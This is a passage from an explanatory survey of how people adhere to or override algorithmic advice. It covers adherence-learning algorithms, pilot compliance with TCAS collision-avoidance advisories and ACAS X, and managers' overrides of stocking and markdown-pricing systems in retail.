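The advice saved the driver 4.18 seconds in total, but allowing for adherence contributed only 0.40 seconds of that. As in the route simulation, most of the benefit came from giving advice at all. Allowing for adherence also eliminated most of the unnecessary lane changes and led to a smaller safety penalty than ordinary learning, though the driver's own habit was safer than either kind of advice.

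Driving also shows how censoring can distort a running average. Most of the time, the advisor will probably recommend staying in lane, which the driver would do anyway. If this happens 90% of the time, a driver with θ = 0.5 will match the advice 95% of the time, and an advisor that counted every match as adherence would estimate θ as 0.95. To avoid this, the advisor should update its estimate only when its recommendation differs from the driver's habit. The researchers leave to future work the case where compliance changes during a journey.

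### Starting from full adherence

Chen and colleagues take a different approach with an algorithm called UCB-AD. It assumes that the designer knows the task and the operator's habit and has to learn only the adherence rates. It repeats four steps:

1. Start with an adherence rate of 1 for every state and recommendation.
2. Compute the best advice for the current rates.
3. Give that advice for one whole task and record what the operator does.
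4. Lower each rate to the highest value that the observations still make plausible, then return to step 2.

Because Chen and colleagues' rate includes matches due to habit, the advisor can estimate it simply by counting matches.

Starting with estimates that are too high avoids the problem described earlier, in which a low estimate keeps the advisor from collecting evidence. Higher adherence never lowers the best achievable return, so the return predicted from overestimated rates is at least as high as the best return any plan can actually achieve. If the advisor's plan achieves its predicted return, it is therefore optimal. If it falls short, the refusals that caused the shortfall also lower the estimate.

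But those refusals can harm people. In the five-state example, suppose the operator's true rate is 0.9, which is too low for the new treatment. A simple 95% upper bound adds √(1.5/n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of recommendations that differ from the habit. The advisor would need about 190 of these recommendations before the bound fell below 0.989. It would have to try the plan on roughly 100 patients, and about nine of them would start the new treatment, fail to continue it properly and end up in the permanent bad outcome. Learning this way is harmless in a video game, but the designer of a hospital system would want to learn θ from some less dangerous decision first.

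#### How long learning takes

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the number of tasks in which the advice falls short of the best by more than ε. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is

H²S²A / ε²,

where H is the number of steps in a task, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Their version of *Flappy Bird* has about 20 steps, 140 positions and three moves. With ε equal to one star, the formula gives 20² × 140² × 3, or about 23.5 million games. A general-purpose method that ignores the structure of the problem has a bound with H³ in place of H², which comes to about 470 million.

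No person would play even the smaller number of games, but these are worst-case limits, and actual learning can be much faster. They are also a poor guide to which method is best. Another algorithm from Chen and colleagues, which doesn't require advance knowledge of the task or the habit, has a bound of H³SA/ε², or only 3.4 million games. Yet UCB-AD learned faster in their simulations. UCB-AD also beat EULER, a leading general-purpose algorithm, with both simulated players. Its total losses during learning were smaller when the players followed 80% of the advice than when they followed 40%.

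All of these players were simulated and had fixed adherence rates. If an operator's adherence fell during learning, UCB-AD would keep giving advice that was too ambitious until enough new refusals had accumulated. A rise in adherence could be worse, because the upper limit might then be below the true rate. If the advisor had already stopped recommending anything but the habit, it would never get the data to correct that limit.

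### Learning from privacy-protected records

Logs of what people did after receiving advice can be sensitive, so *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* presents a method for learning from records with random noise added. The method estimates the average loss that follows each recommendation, rather than θ or the habit. This average includes the effect of refusals, whatever their cause.

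In the car-following example, a server holds past accelerations grouped by the recommendation the driver received. In each round, the advisor asks for 60 records for one recommendation. The server draws them at random, adds noise to each and sends them. The advisor then rounds each value to the nearest of the five possible accelerations. With the least noise tested, a driver who held a steady speed appears to have done so only about a third of the time.

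The advisor knows the distribution of the noise, so it can correct for the average distortion. In a simplified case, drivers either comply or don't, and the noise reverses 20% of the records. If a share p complied, the expected share of records showing compliance is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). If 62% of the records show compliance, the estimate of p is 70%. The correction magnifies random error, so the advisor needs about three times as many records to get the same precision as it would without noise.

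The advisor chooses which recommendation to query next using the same optimistic principle as UCB-AD. It picks the one that could still turn out to be the best, given the uncertainty. If a limit on non-compliance is available, the advisor can first use the test described earlier to rule out some candidates without requesting any records.

The simulations used 3.2 million synthetic records for each recommendation and 100 rounds of requests. The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on a number ε (unrelated to the ε above). Apart from a small allowance, changing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At 45% compliance, the figures were:

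| Standard deviation of the noise (m/s²) | Privacy loss ε | Factor e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15.6 | about 6 million |
| 0.70 | 1.86 | about 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | about 1.6 |

The method performed well against advice that ignores compliance, but that comparison used the lowest noise level, where the privacy guarantee is a factor of six million and so offers almost no protection. When the standard deviation of the noise rises above 0.70, privacy improves more slowly and the quality of the advice falls sharply, so a value near 0.70 looks like the most reasonable compromise.

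The method assumes that drivers' responses stayed the same over the period the records cover. If drivers became more compliant halfway through, the advisor would learn the best advice for a mixture of past and present drivers, and drawing more samples from the same records wouldn't correct the error. The server could delete the older records, but that would weaken the privacy guarantee, because the advisor would draw each remaining record more often.

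### When the advice changes the rate

A designer can also model the changes in adherence explicitly. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, do so for health apps that send daily recommendations. They give each patient a level of engagement that changes from day to day:

engagement tomorrow = a × engagement today + effect of being asked + effect of complying + noise.

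The constant a, between 0 and 1, determines how long engagement lasts. The probability of complying is an S-shaped function of engagement and also depends on the type of recommendation.

To choose realistic values, Pulick and colleagues used data from a trial with 16 participants that lasted up to four working weeks. Every hour of the working day, each participant randomly received no message, a prompt to stand up or a prompt to take a short walk. The fitted model suggests that prompts tended to lower engagement, especially prompts to walk, while complying tended to raise it. These estimates are uncertain because the trial was small. The researchers also did not use the data to test their model against alternatives.

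If the model is right, a participant has no single adherence rate, because the rate depends partly on how many prompts they receive. An app that sent twice as many prompts as a trial might therefore have a lower average rate than the one measured in the trial.

To guarantee that the app learns such a model accurately, Pulick and colleagues require it to choose some recommendations at random throughout. The error then shrinks with the square root of time, so halving it takes four times as many days.

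UCB-BOLD's developers tested the learning algorithm on 100 synthetic patients over 730 simulated days. For about 30% to 40% of the patients, a fixed recommendation or a method that ignored future engagement often did nearly as well as the best possible policy. Planning for changes in engagement helped most among the patients for whom each method worked worst, where UCB-BOLD's shortfall from the best policy was between a third and a half of the next-best method's. The comparison favours UCB-BOLD because the synthetic patients were simulated with the equation it assumes and the algorithm could observe their engagement exactly. The trial with real participants did not measure engagement, and an app would have to rely on users' self-reports.

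## Pilots and collision-avoidance instructions

Researchers have tested most methods of estimating adherence on simulated operators, but aviation offers data on real ones. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend, the aircraft also radios that instruction to the ground, where radar records the aircraft's subsequent path.

Every large passenger or cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates the time until each one's closest approach. It first issues a traffic alert so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If a collision still seems possible roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.

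Pilots seldom receive a collision-avoidance advisory. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There*, report one for every 6,567 flight hours in busy European airspace. International rules require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In the United States, pilots may also decline to follow an advisory if they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep a safe distance from it. Failure to follow an advisory contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

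### How one advisory leads to the next

Suppose TCAS issues an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. It then reassesses the situation every second. If the other aircraft starts to climb too, TCAS can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it to a descent. Once the two aircraft are far enough apart, TCAS weakens the advisory to "level off" so that the pilot doesn't stray further than necessary from the assigned altitude.

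The best next instruction depends on how the pilot responded to the last one. A pilot who ignored an instruction to climb may still have time to descend, while a pilot who has just begun to climb would have to stop climbing first. Collision avoidance is therefore a sequential problem like insulin dosing, but it unfolds over seconds rather than days.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of European radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. They analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and 169 second advisories. Most second advisories were weaker than the first. In 63 of the 138 cases where the second advisory was to level off, pilots climbed or descended further than it allowed, perhaps because they wanted more distance from the other aircraft.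 Another 29 second advisories were to climb or descend, and pilots followed nine of them correctly. These 29 include the most urgent cases, in which the first manoeuvre isn't working, but they are too few to give a reliable compliance rate.

### Two ways to judge the same flights

The best-known figure from the EUROCONTROL study is that pilots correctly followed only 38% of first advisories. They responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 5%, and flew in the opposite direction in 34%. These figures come from what Michalski and Drozdowski call Method A, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory required.

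Eight seconds may be too short to show whether a pilot is following an advisory. The international standard assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 ft/min every second. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min when TCAS issues a climb advisory. A pilot who responds exactly as the standard assumes is still descending at about 550 ft/min after eight seconds, which Method A counts as an opposite response. After 12 seconds, the aircraft is climbing at about 1,380 ft/min, and Method A counts the advisory as followed because it allows a shortfall of 300 ft/min.

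After experts raised this problem, the researchers added Method B. It takes account of the aircraft's vertical speed at the time of the advisory, the five-second reaction time and the limit on acceleration. A response is opposite only if the pilot actually changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. The two methods give very different results for the same radar recordings:

| Response to first advisory | Method A, after 8 s | Method A, after 12 s | Method B, after 8 s | Method B, after 12 s |
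|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The claim that pilots fly a third of advisories in the wrong direction is almost certainly wrong. Of the 348 opposite responses under Method A, 315 were to advisories to level off. These include responses where the pilot was slowing a climb but had not quite stopped climbing after eight seconds. Under Method B, only one response to the 759 level-off advisories was opposite.

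Michalski and Drozdowski caution that only onboard recordings could show which method is better. Radar updates about every four seconds, so the exact time of an advisory is uncertain. The tracking software also smooths altitudes and vertical speeds, which can hide a quick manoeuvre. Airlines have better data from their own flight recorders but rarely share them. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now recommends Method B and planned to add it to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025. No newer European rate seems to have replaced these figures, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary last updated in March 2025, still gives them.

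Advisories to climb or descend demand more than levelling off, and even when measured by Method B, only 31% of pilots were following them after eight seconds. Another 39% responded weakly and 23% did not respond at all.

### Why the published rates differ

Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, found a higher response rate for the same two kinds of advisory. They used radar recordings of 80,955 encounters, mostly near large US airports, in which the first advisory was to climb or descend, and found that pilots responded in 56% of them. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds, although TCAS instructs pilots to reach 1,500 ft/min.

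| Source | Advisories | Test of compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski | All types assessed, Europe | Required vertical speed after 8 s (Method A) | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski | Climb and descend, Europe | Adequate manoeuvre after 8 s (Method B) | 31% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski | Climb and descend, Europe | Any clear move in the right direction after 8 s (Method B) | 73% |
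| Londner and Moss | Climb and descend, US | At least 400 ft/min within 15 s | 56% |

European pilots look either much worse or much better than American pilots at following collision-avoidance instructions, depending on the definition of compliance. The table gives no good reason to think the two groups differ.

The American rate also measures agreement with the advice rather than adherence to it. Some aircraft were already moving in the recommended direction when the advisory came, and these counted as responding even if the pilot did nothing. Londner and Moss report that 52% of the aircraft had a vertical speed of at least 500 ft/min at that moment and that only 35% had to reverse direction, so at least 17% were already climbing or descending as advised. Excluding that 17% lowers the response rate from 56% to about 47%.

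Simulator studies avoid the problems of radar data but introduce others. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested airline pilots in a flight simulator connected to a simulated air traffic control system, where they joined busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. The pilots complied fully in 68% of the runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. If full compliance means compliance throughout, pilots in the other 32% of runs were out of compliance for about 11% of the time on average, so many of the failures may have been brief.

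The pilots also knew that they were in an experiment, which could raise compliance. But Pritchett and Fleming urged them to use their best judgement to resolve traffic events, which could lower compliance by making refusal seem more acceptable.

Pilots' own reports suggest that refusals are much rarer. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a EUROCONTROL leaflet, describes a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries and puts the share of advisories not followed at 15%. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a simulation study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites an estimate of 11% from the same survey. These figures are probably lower than the radar results because some pilots who climbed too slowly remember having followed the advisory, and some who ignored one prefer not to mention it.

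### How the encounter affects the response

Londner and Moss wanted to know how much the response depends on the situation. They fitted a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, together with the probabilities. In the network they selected, the response depended directly on five features of the encounter:

- whether the pilot had to reverse the aircraft's vertical direction
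- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory was to climb or descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's vertical speed.

The first two had the strongest influence:

| Type of encounter | Share of encounters | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| Not on parallel approaches | 68% | 62% |
| On parallel approaches | 32% | 45% |
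| Reversal of direction needed, not on parallel approaches | 19.5% | 47% |
| Reversal of direction needed, on parallel approaches | 15.7% | 7% |

The last row has a simple explanation. An aircraft about to land is descending, so an advisory to climb usually means abandoning the landing and trying again. The pilots can often see the aircraft approaching the other runway, and they know that TCAS tends to issue unnecessary advisories in this situation. Refusing may be safe. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet in altitude.

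At the other extreme, the response rate was 99.98% for a group of aircraft that received an advisory to descend while already descending towards parallel runways at 500 to 1,000 ft/min. These pilots only had to keep descending, so the rate is almost no evidence of their willingness to follow TCAS. An overall rate of 56% averages such cases with others in which nearly everyone refused.

Londner and Moss measured how well the network predicts whether a pilot will respond. Its typical error was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving every pilot the same 56% chance of responding produces an error of about 0.50, the lowest possible for any single fixed prediction.

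#### The cost of using an average

An accurate average response rate can also give a wrong estimate of safety. Suppose two types of encounter are equally common. In the more dangerous type, following the advisory lowers the probability of a near collision by 0.8, and half of the pilots respond. In the less dangerous type, it lowers the probability by 0.1, and 82% respond. The average response rate is 66%. Applying that average to both types predicts a mean reduction of 0.30, but the true reduction is 0.24 because pilots respond less often in the encounters where following the advisory reduces the risk more.

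Londner and Moss tested whether this happens in a more realistic setting. They simulated almost four million encounters, many of them dangerous, and weighted each one by how likely it is in US airspace. They compared two models of the pilot in encounters that began with an advisory to climb or descend. One used a 66% probability of responding in every encounter, and the other used the network's probability for each encounter, which also averaged 66%. The collision risk was higher with the second model, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one had it.

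These percentages are less certain than the general point, because the network learned from real encounters, few of which were dangerous. Some of its lowest response rates probably came from pilots who could see the other aircraft and safely ignored TCAS. Londner and Moss applied the same rates to simulated aircraft flying straight at each other, where real pilots might respond much more often. They acknowledge this mismatch. Still, a designer who assumes one adherence rate for all situations will get a biased safety estimate whenever pilots' actual adherence is correlated with the benefit of following the instruction.

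### Designing for pilots who respond late

Researchers modeled pilots' responses to collision-avoidance instructions probabilistically long before Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's work. The rules in TCAS assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory replaced these rules with an MDP, but at first they also assumed that the pilot always responds on schedule. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer then modeled the pilot's response as random in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011).

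In the main model, a pilot begins to follow a first advisory with probability 1/6 as soon as it is received, and with the same probability in each following second until they respond. The average delay is five seconds, the same as in the standard, but 16% of pilots take at least ten seconds. A pilot who has started to follow an advisory continues until it changes, unlike an operator who decides again at every step.

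Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer modelled pilots' responses to a strengthened or reversed TCAS advisory in two ways. In both versions, the pilot follows the new instruction with probability 1/4 at each second, so the average delay is three seconds. In the simpler version, a pilot who does not respond at once ignores all advisories until then. In the version with memory, a pilot who was following the old advisory keeps following it until switching to the new one. After a reversal from "descend" to "climb", such a pilot continues down towards the other aircraft, so the best policy is to reverse earlier.

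The state of the MDP includes the aircraft's positions and speeds, the current advisory and how the pilot is responding to it. A near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for a first alert, 0.009 for a strengthened advisory and 0.01 for a reversal. A computer solves the MDP in advance by the same general method as for any MDP with refusals, and stores the results in tables.

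During a flight, the system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is following its advisories, so it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability every second from the aircraft's vertical speed. If the aircraft does not start to descend after an advisory to descend, the probability that the pilot is following it falls. The system then weights the expected cost of each possible next advisory by these probabilities. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for "climb", so the system issued a "descend" advisory. TCAS gave the same advisory six seconds later, which was too late to prevent a near collision.

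#### Half a million simulated encounters

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared TCAS with three optimised systems in half a million encounters generated from a model based on nine months of radar data. In each encounter, only one of the two aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The table shows near collisions per 100,000 encounters for each kind of simulated pilot.

| System | Random response, simpler version | Random response with memory | Always on time | Encounters with an alert |
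|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 26.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 | 47.5% |
| Optimised for pilots who are always on time | 14.0 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for the simpler random response | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 12.9% |
| Optimised for random response with memory | 7.9 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 13.0% |

When pilots respond at random, planning for it roughly halves the risk, from 14.0 to 7.2. When they respond punctually, the risk is about the same with or without this planning, since the difference between 5.9 and 5.8 is well within the margin of error. Planning for random responses raises the share of encounters with alerts from 11.5% to 12.9%.

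Most of the improvement over TCAS comes from replacing its old rules with an optimised system, rather than from adding the pilot model. With the simpler random pilots, the replacement lowers the number of near collisions from 26.9 to 14.0, and the pilot model lowers it by another 6.8. The optimised systems strengthen their advisories in about 4% to 6% of encounters, compared with just over 1% for TCAS. They therefore depend more on pilots obeying a second instruction, which may be a weakness.

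#### Pilots who never start

The researchers chose the probability of 1/6 to match the standard five-second delay, not to fit pilots' recorded behaviour. Later EUROCONTROL data allow a rough check. Under Method B, 63 pilots had not responded to an advisory to climb or descend after eight seconds. The advisory had ended by 12 seconds for 22 of them. The model predicts that about 21 of the remaining 41 would begin to respond in those four seconds, or about 17 if a response takes a second to show up on radar. In the data, only one had made even a weak response in the right direction by then, while 36 were still not responding and four had moved the wrong way.

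Some of the 22 pilots whose advisories ended may have responded, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that many unresponsive pilots have decided not to follow the advisory or have not noticed it, rather than being slow to respond. A model with the right average delay can leave out this group entirely. In the simulations, almost every pilot responds eventually, so waiting or repeating an instruction is more worthwhile than it would be with a pilot who has decided not to follow it.

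### ACAS X

This research led to the ACAS X family of systems. ACAS Xa, the version for large commercial aircraft, is the intended successor to TCAS. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how the developers kept the main elements of the approach: probabilistic models of pilots and aircraft, and advice optimised in advance and stored in tables. The system also uses probabilities for the aircraft's positions and speeds, because its measurements contain errors.

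The developers still had to use a lot of judgement. Early versions, much like the 2011 model, penalised only near collisions, first advisories, and advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. When the system gave unacceptable advice in simulations, the developers added further penalties and optimised again. The finished system is therefore optimal only for the penalties that people chose by adjusting them until they found its behaviour acceptable.

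The Dutch study cites a recent evaluation in which ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16% to 24% compared with TCAS if all pilots followed their advisories, and by 47% if one of the two crews did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories. The larger benefit when one crew did not respond is consistent with a system designed for imperfect pilots, but the evaluation does not isolate the effect of the pilot model.

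#### Stubborn and changeable pilots

Safety studies usually represent refusal with a simple formula. If R is the probability that a pilot responds, then

risk = R × (risk if both crews respond) + (1 − R) × (risk if one crew never responds).

This is the all-or-nothing model from earlier, in which a single decision covers the whole sequence. It also leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. If both aircraft have the system and each crew independently responds with probability 0.9, exactly one crew fails to respond in 18% of encounters and both fail in 1%. With R = 0.9, the formula includes a single failure in 10% of encounters and two failures in none.

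The Dutch study used random simulation instead, with eight sets of 50,000 artificial encounters and 20 runs of each encounter when the conditions were random. Reaction times and accelerations varied from run to run. Two of the simulated pilots followed a first advisory with probability 0.9 but differed in what they did next:

- The "stubborn" pilot sticks to the first decision, whether it was to respond or not.
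- The "reconciliating" pilot follows a later advisory with probability 0.95 after following the previous one, and 0.90 after ignoring it.

The stubborn pilot still ignores 10% of second advisories, while the reconciliating pilot ignores only 5.5%. The stubborn pilot's rate is closer to the European radar data for between eight and 12 seconds, although those data concern a single advisory, not a change from one to the next.

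Pilots' behaviour contributed more to the remaining risk than the type of encounter or sensor errors. Whether pilots responded also affected the risk much more than whether the aircraft used TCAS or ACAS Xa. In the most complicated encounters, with sensor errors but both crews responding as the standard assumes, ACAS Xa had only about 13% fewer near collisions than TCAS. Conventional methods often underestimated the risk, and by a larger amount for ACAS Xa, which made the new system look better than it was. The encounters did not represent any particular airspace, and the study used a development version of ACAS Xa, so the results are a better guide to which factors matter than to the actual risk.

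### Training or automation

If unresponsive pilots account for so much of the risk, persuading more of them to respond could help more than improving the advice. Pilot and controller associations favour training. After the first EUROCONTROL results, FlightGlobal reported that the pilots' association IFALPA had warned crews not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display. The warning addresses the most common reason for refusal. *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that 45% of refusals in the pilot survey happened because the crew had seen the other aircraft.

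Pritchett and Fleming found that their training programme was effective but that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. In an earlier simulator experiment, however, Pritchett and Hansman (*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, 1997) found that pilots approaching parallel runways agreed with alerts significantly more often when the display was consistent with the alerts' logic.

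The content of the training probably matters too. *Training pilots for collision avoidance* describes training in which pilots received conflicting information from TCAS and a controller in a realistic simulator. Afterwards, they complied more often when such a conflict arose. This is promising because these conflicts lead to refusals. But pilots may go years without an advisory, and a simulator test cannot show how much of the training they will remember by then.

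The alternative is to have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories* (Pritchett, 2014) describes a function called Auto-RA, which carries out an advisory automatically if the autopilot is on. Airbus offers a similar function and another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. On the scale of automation described at the start, automatic execution moves the pilot from approving the advice to vetoing it. It would no longer matter if the pilot missed an advisory or reacted slowly.

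Pilots who disagree with the advisory can still switch off automatic execution. In the simulator experiment in *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance*, automatic execution improved compliance overall, but pilots disengaged it in some of the situations in which pilots had previously failed to fly the manoeuvre by hand. After the manoeuvre, the autopilot's settings were not always suitable for returning to the route the controller had assigned.

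Pritchett and Fleming also found mixed results. Auto-RA increased the share of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time the aircraft was in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This manoeuvre is alarming for a pilot to watch, and switching off the autopilot halfway through could be worse than never starting it. Automation therefore seems to help most when pilots are slow or inattentive, while training can also address their reasons for refusing.

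Designers and controllers can also reduce the number of unnecessary advisories. About two thirds of the advisories in the European study were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude quickly and another is flying at the next level. The controllers' association IFATCA advises its members not to make pilots maintain a high vertical speed all the way to their assigned altitude unless necessary. Fewer unnecessary advisories would probably raise the measured compliance rate even if pilots behaved no differently. For example, excluding just the parallel approaches raises the American rate from 56% to 62%.

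## Overrides in retail and warehouses

Researchers can find out whether overrides help more easily in retail than in aviation. A retailer makes thousands of decisions a week about stock and prices, and it can check the results in its sales records. It can also forbid overrides in a random group of stores and compare their results with those of other stores, whereas no aviation authority would allow such an experiment with collision warnings.

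### Car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool recommended changes to each store's range, such as dropping a part, and the merchants in charge of the range could override it. They overrode 71.24% of the recommendations. For each part, the experiment randomly assigned stores either to the tool's decisions or to the merchants' discretion. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

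This average combines opposite effects. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because the tool learns from past sales, and a new part has few. A merchant may know, long before it appears in the sales data, that a popular car is reaching the age when its brake pads wear out. The merchant has little to add about a part that has sold steadily for ten years.

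A retailer would do better to allow overrides for growing products and withdraw the right as those products mature. Abolishing all overrides based only on their average effect would lose the merchants' contribution on growing products.

Another study of a car-parts retailer shows how often managers were right. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by the accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole, describes a company that supplies nearly half a million parts, of which a typical store has room for about 25,000. A model recommends what each store should stock, and a handful of managers can override it. In one product category they overrode about 48% of recommendations. The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown of all decisions:

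| | Managers followed the model | Managers overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Following was right | 43% | 38% |
| Overriding was right | 10% | 10% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Managers made the right decision 53% of the time, but would have been right about 81% of the time if they had never overridden the model. They overrode 47% of the recommendations that they should have followed and 50% of those that they should have overridden. Overrides in this category were therefore almost unrelated to the quality of the advice, much as the mixture model assumes. The researchers judged the decisions with hindsight, so some sensible overrides probably count as mistakes.

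Even here, overrides improved decisions about new parts and parts with volatile demand, but managers overrode the model only slightly more often in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 50%. It seems that the managers had useful information about some parts but were not nearly selective enough about when to use it.

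### Private information and private motives

Retailers allow overrides mainly because employees may have *private information* that the advisor lacks. But employees may also have *private motives*, aims that differ from the advisor's. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) considered both in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*. They expected store managers to depart from a system's order advice if the managers thought the system was poor, or if their incentives differed from its aim of minimising costs.

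A study of orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets found that managers consistently ordered earlier than the system recommended, which moved deliveries from busy days to quieter ones. They were especially keen to receive bulky items early.

Ordering early increases the stock in the shop, so it was a mistake by the system's criteria. But those criteria left out the cost of unpacking a delivery on a busy Saturday, which takes staff away from customers. The managers' wish for an easier Saturday therefore partly reflected a real cost to the company. It made sense to include that cost in the system, and van Donselaar and colleagues used the managers' behaviour to devise a better ordering method.

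Private information played a clearer part in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, which compared shops that were given a recommendation system with others in the same chain that were not. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended, and said in interviews that they expected demand to rise. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. These results combine the effects of the system and the managers' changes, so they don't show how much the overrides contributed.

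Workers sometimes override recommendations to avoid extra work. HKUST (2022) describes a field experiment with a Japanese drinks company, in which an algorithm recommended which products to put in each vending machine. The company rewarded workers for higher sales, but they were reluctant to follow the advice, mainly because it gave them more to do. Suppose changing the products in a machine earns the company 10 and the worker 1, but the worker would want at least 2 for the effort. The worker will refuse even if they are certain the advice is right, so better evidence of the algorithm's accuracy would not help, but a bonus for making the change might.

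Effort can't have been the only reason, because workers followed the advice more readily when the algorithm used their own sales forecasts. The forecasts may have improved the advice, or people may prefer advice they helped produce. Laboratory studies of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, would support the second explanation.

Employees' overrides may also reflect somebody else's motives. The car-parts retailer in the study by Choi and colleagues supplied both its own stores and independent ones. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but 37% of overrides for independent stores reduced the recommended stock, compared with only 7% for company stores. Managers reported that independent owners were more careful with cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. Under this pressure, managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

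The adherence rate was the same for both kinds of store, so it would not reveal this pressure. Whether the overrides were mistakes also depends on whose interests count, since an owner with little cash may reasonably prefer a half-empty shelf to a part that takes a year to sell.

### Markdown prices at Zara

Better information and conflicting aims do not explain all overrides. Country managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara overrode their pricing system in a large share of cases, even though it was designed to maximise revenue and they earned incentive pay in proportion to revenue.

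In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied Zara's end-of-season sales, which last about 10 to 12 weeks. Each week, the manager responsible for a country decides how far to cut prices. Prices can only fall during a sale, and once two groups of products reach the same price, they must be priced the same until the sale ends. Each price cut therefore restricts later decisions. If a manager cuts a jumper from €30 to €20 in the second week, the system cannot recommend €25 in the third.

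Zara's system forecasts demand and calculates the prices that maximise revenue over the rest of the sale. It repeats the calculation each week, so it can adjust when a manager overrides a price. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system increased revenue from the sales by 5.8%. After the pilot, Zara expected managers to adopt the system's recommendations willingly.

#### How often managers agreed

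Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca counted a manager as adhering only if the final price was exactly the recommended one. In the sale that followed the autumn and winter season of 2010, the results were:

| Manager's price | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Same as recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could measure agreement but not adherence. In at least half the cases, the system recommended leaving the price unchanged, which managers would often have done anyway, so θ was probably well below 61%.

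Such a strict measure could also exaggerate disagreement by counting a difference of a few cents as an override, but this doesn't seem to have been a big problem at Zara. When managers overrode the system, their price differed from the recommended one by about 30% on average, although a few extreme cases raise this average.

#### An old rule of thumb

Before Zara introduced the system, managers usually cut a price if the stock was selling too slowly to clear by the end of the sale. They also liked to merge groups of products at one price, which left them with fewer decisions. Neither habit maximises revenue. Suppose a shop can sell 80 of its 100 remaining jumpers at €20 each, or all 100 at €15. The higher price brings in €1,600 and the lower one €1,500, but a manager who dislikes leftover stock will choose €15.

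The data fit this explanation. The probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for every extra week the stock was likely to last, in both own-store and franchise countries. The screen still displayed the old stock figures prominently, which may have encouraged managers to keep using their old rule.

Own-store managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the system with each additional price they had to set in a product group, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The franchise result is statistically weaker. Both groups seem to have simplified a harder task, own-store managers by returning to their old rule and franchise managers by leaving more of it to the system.

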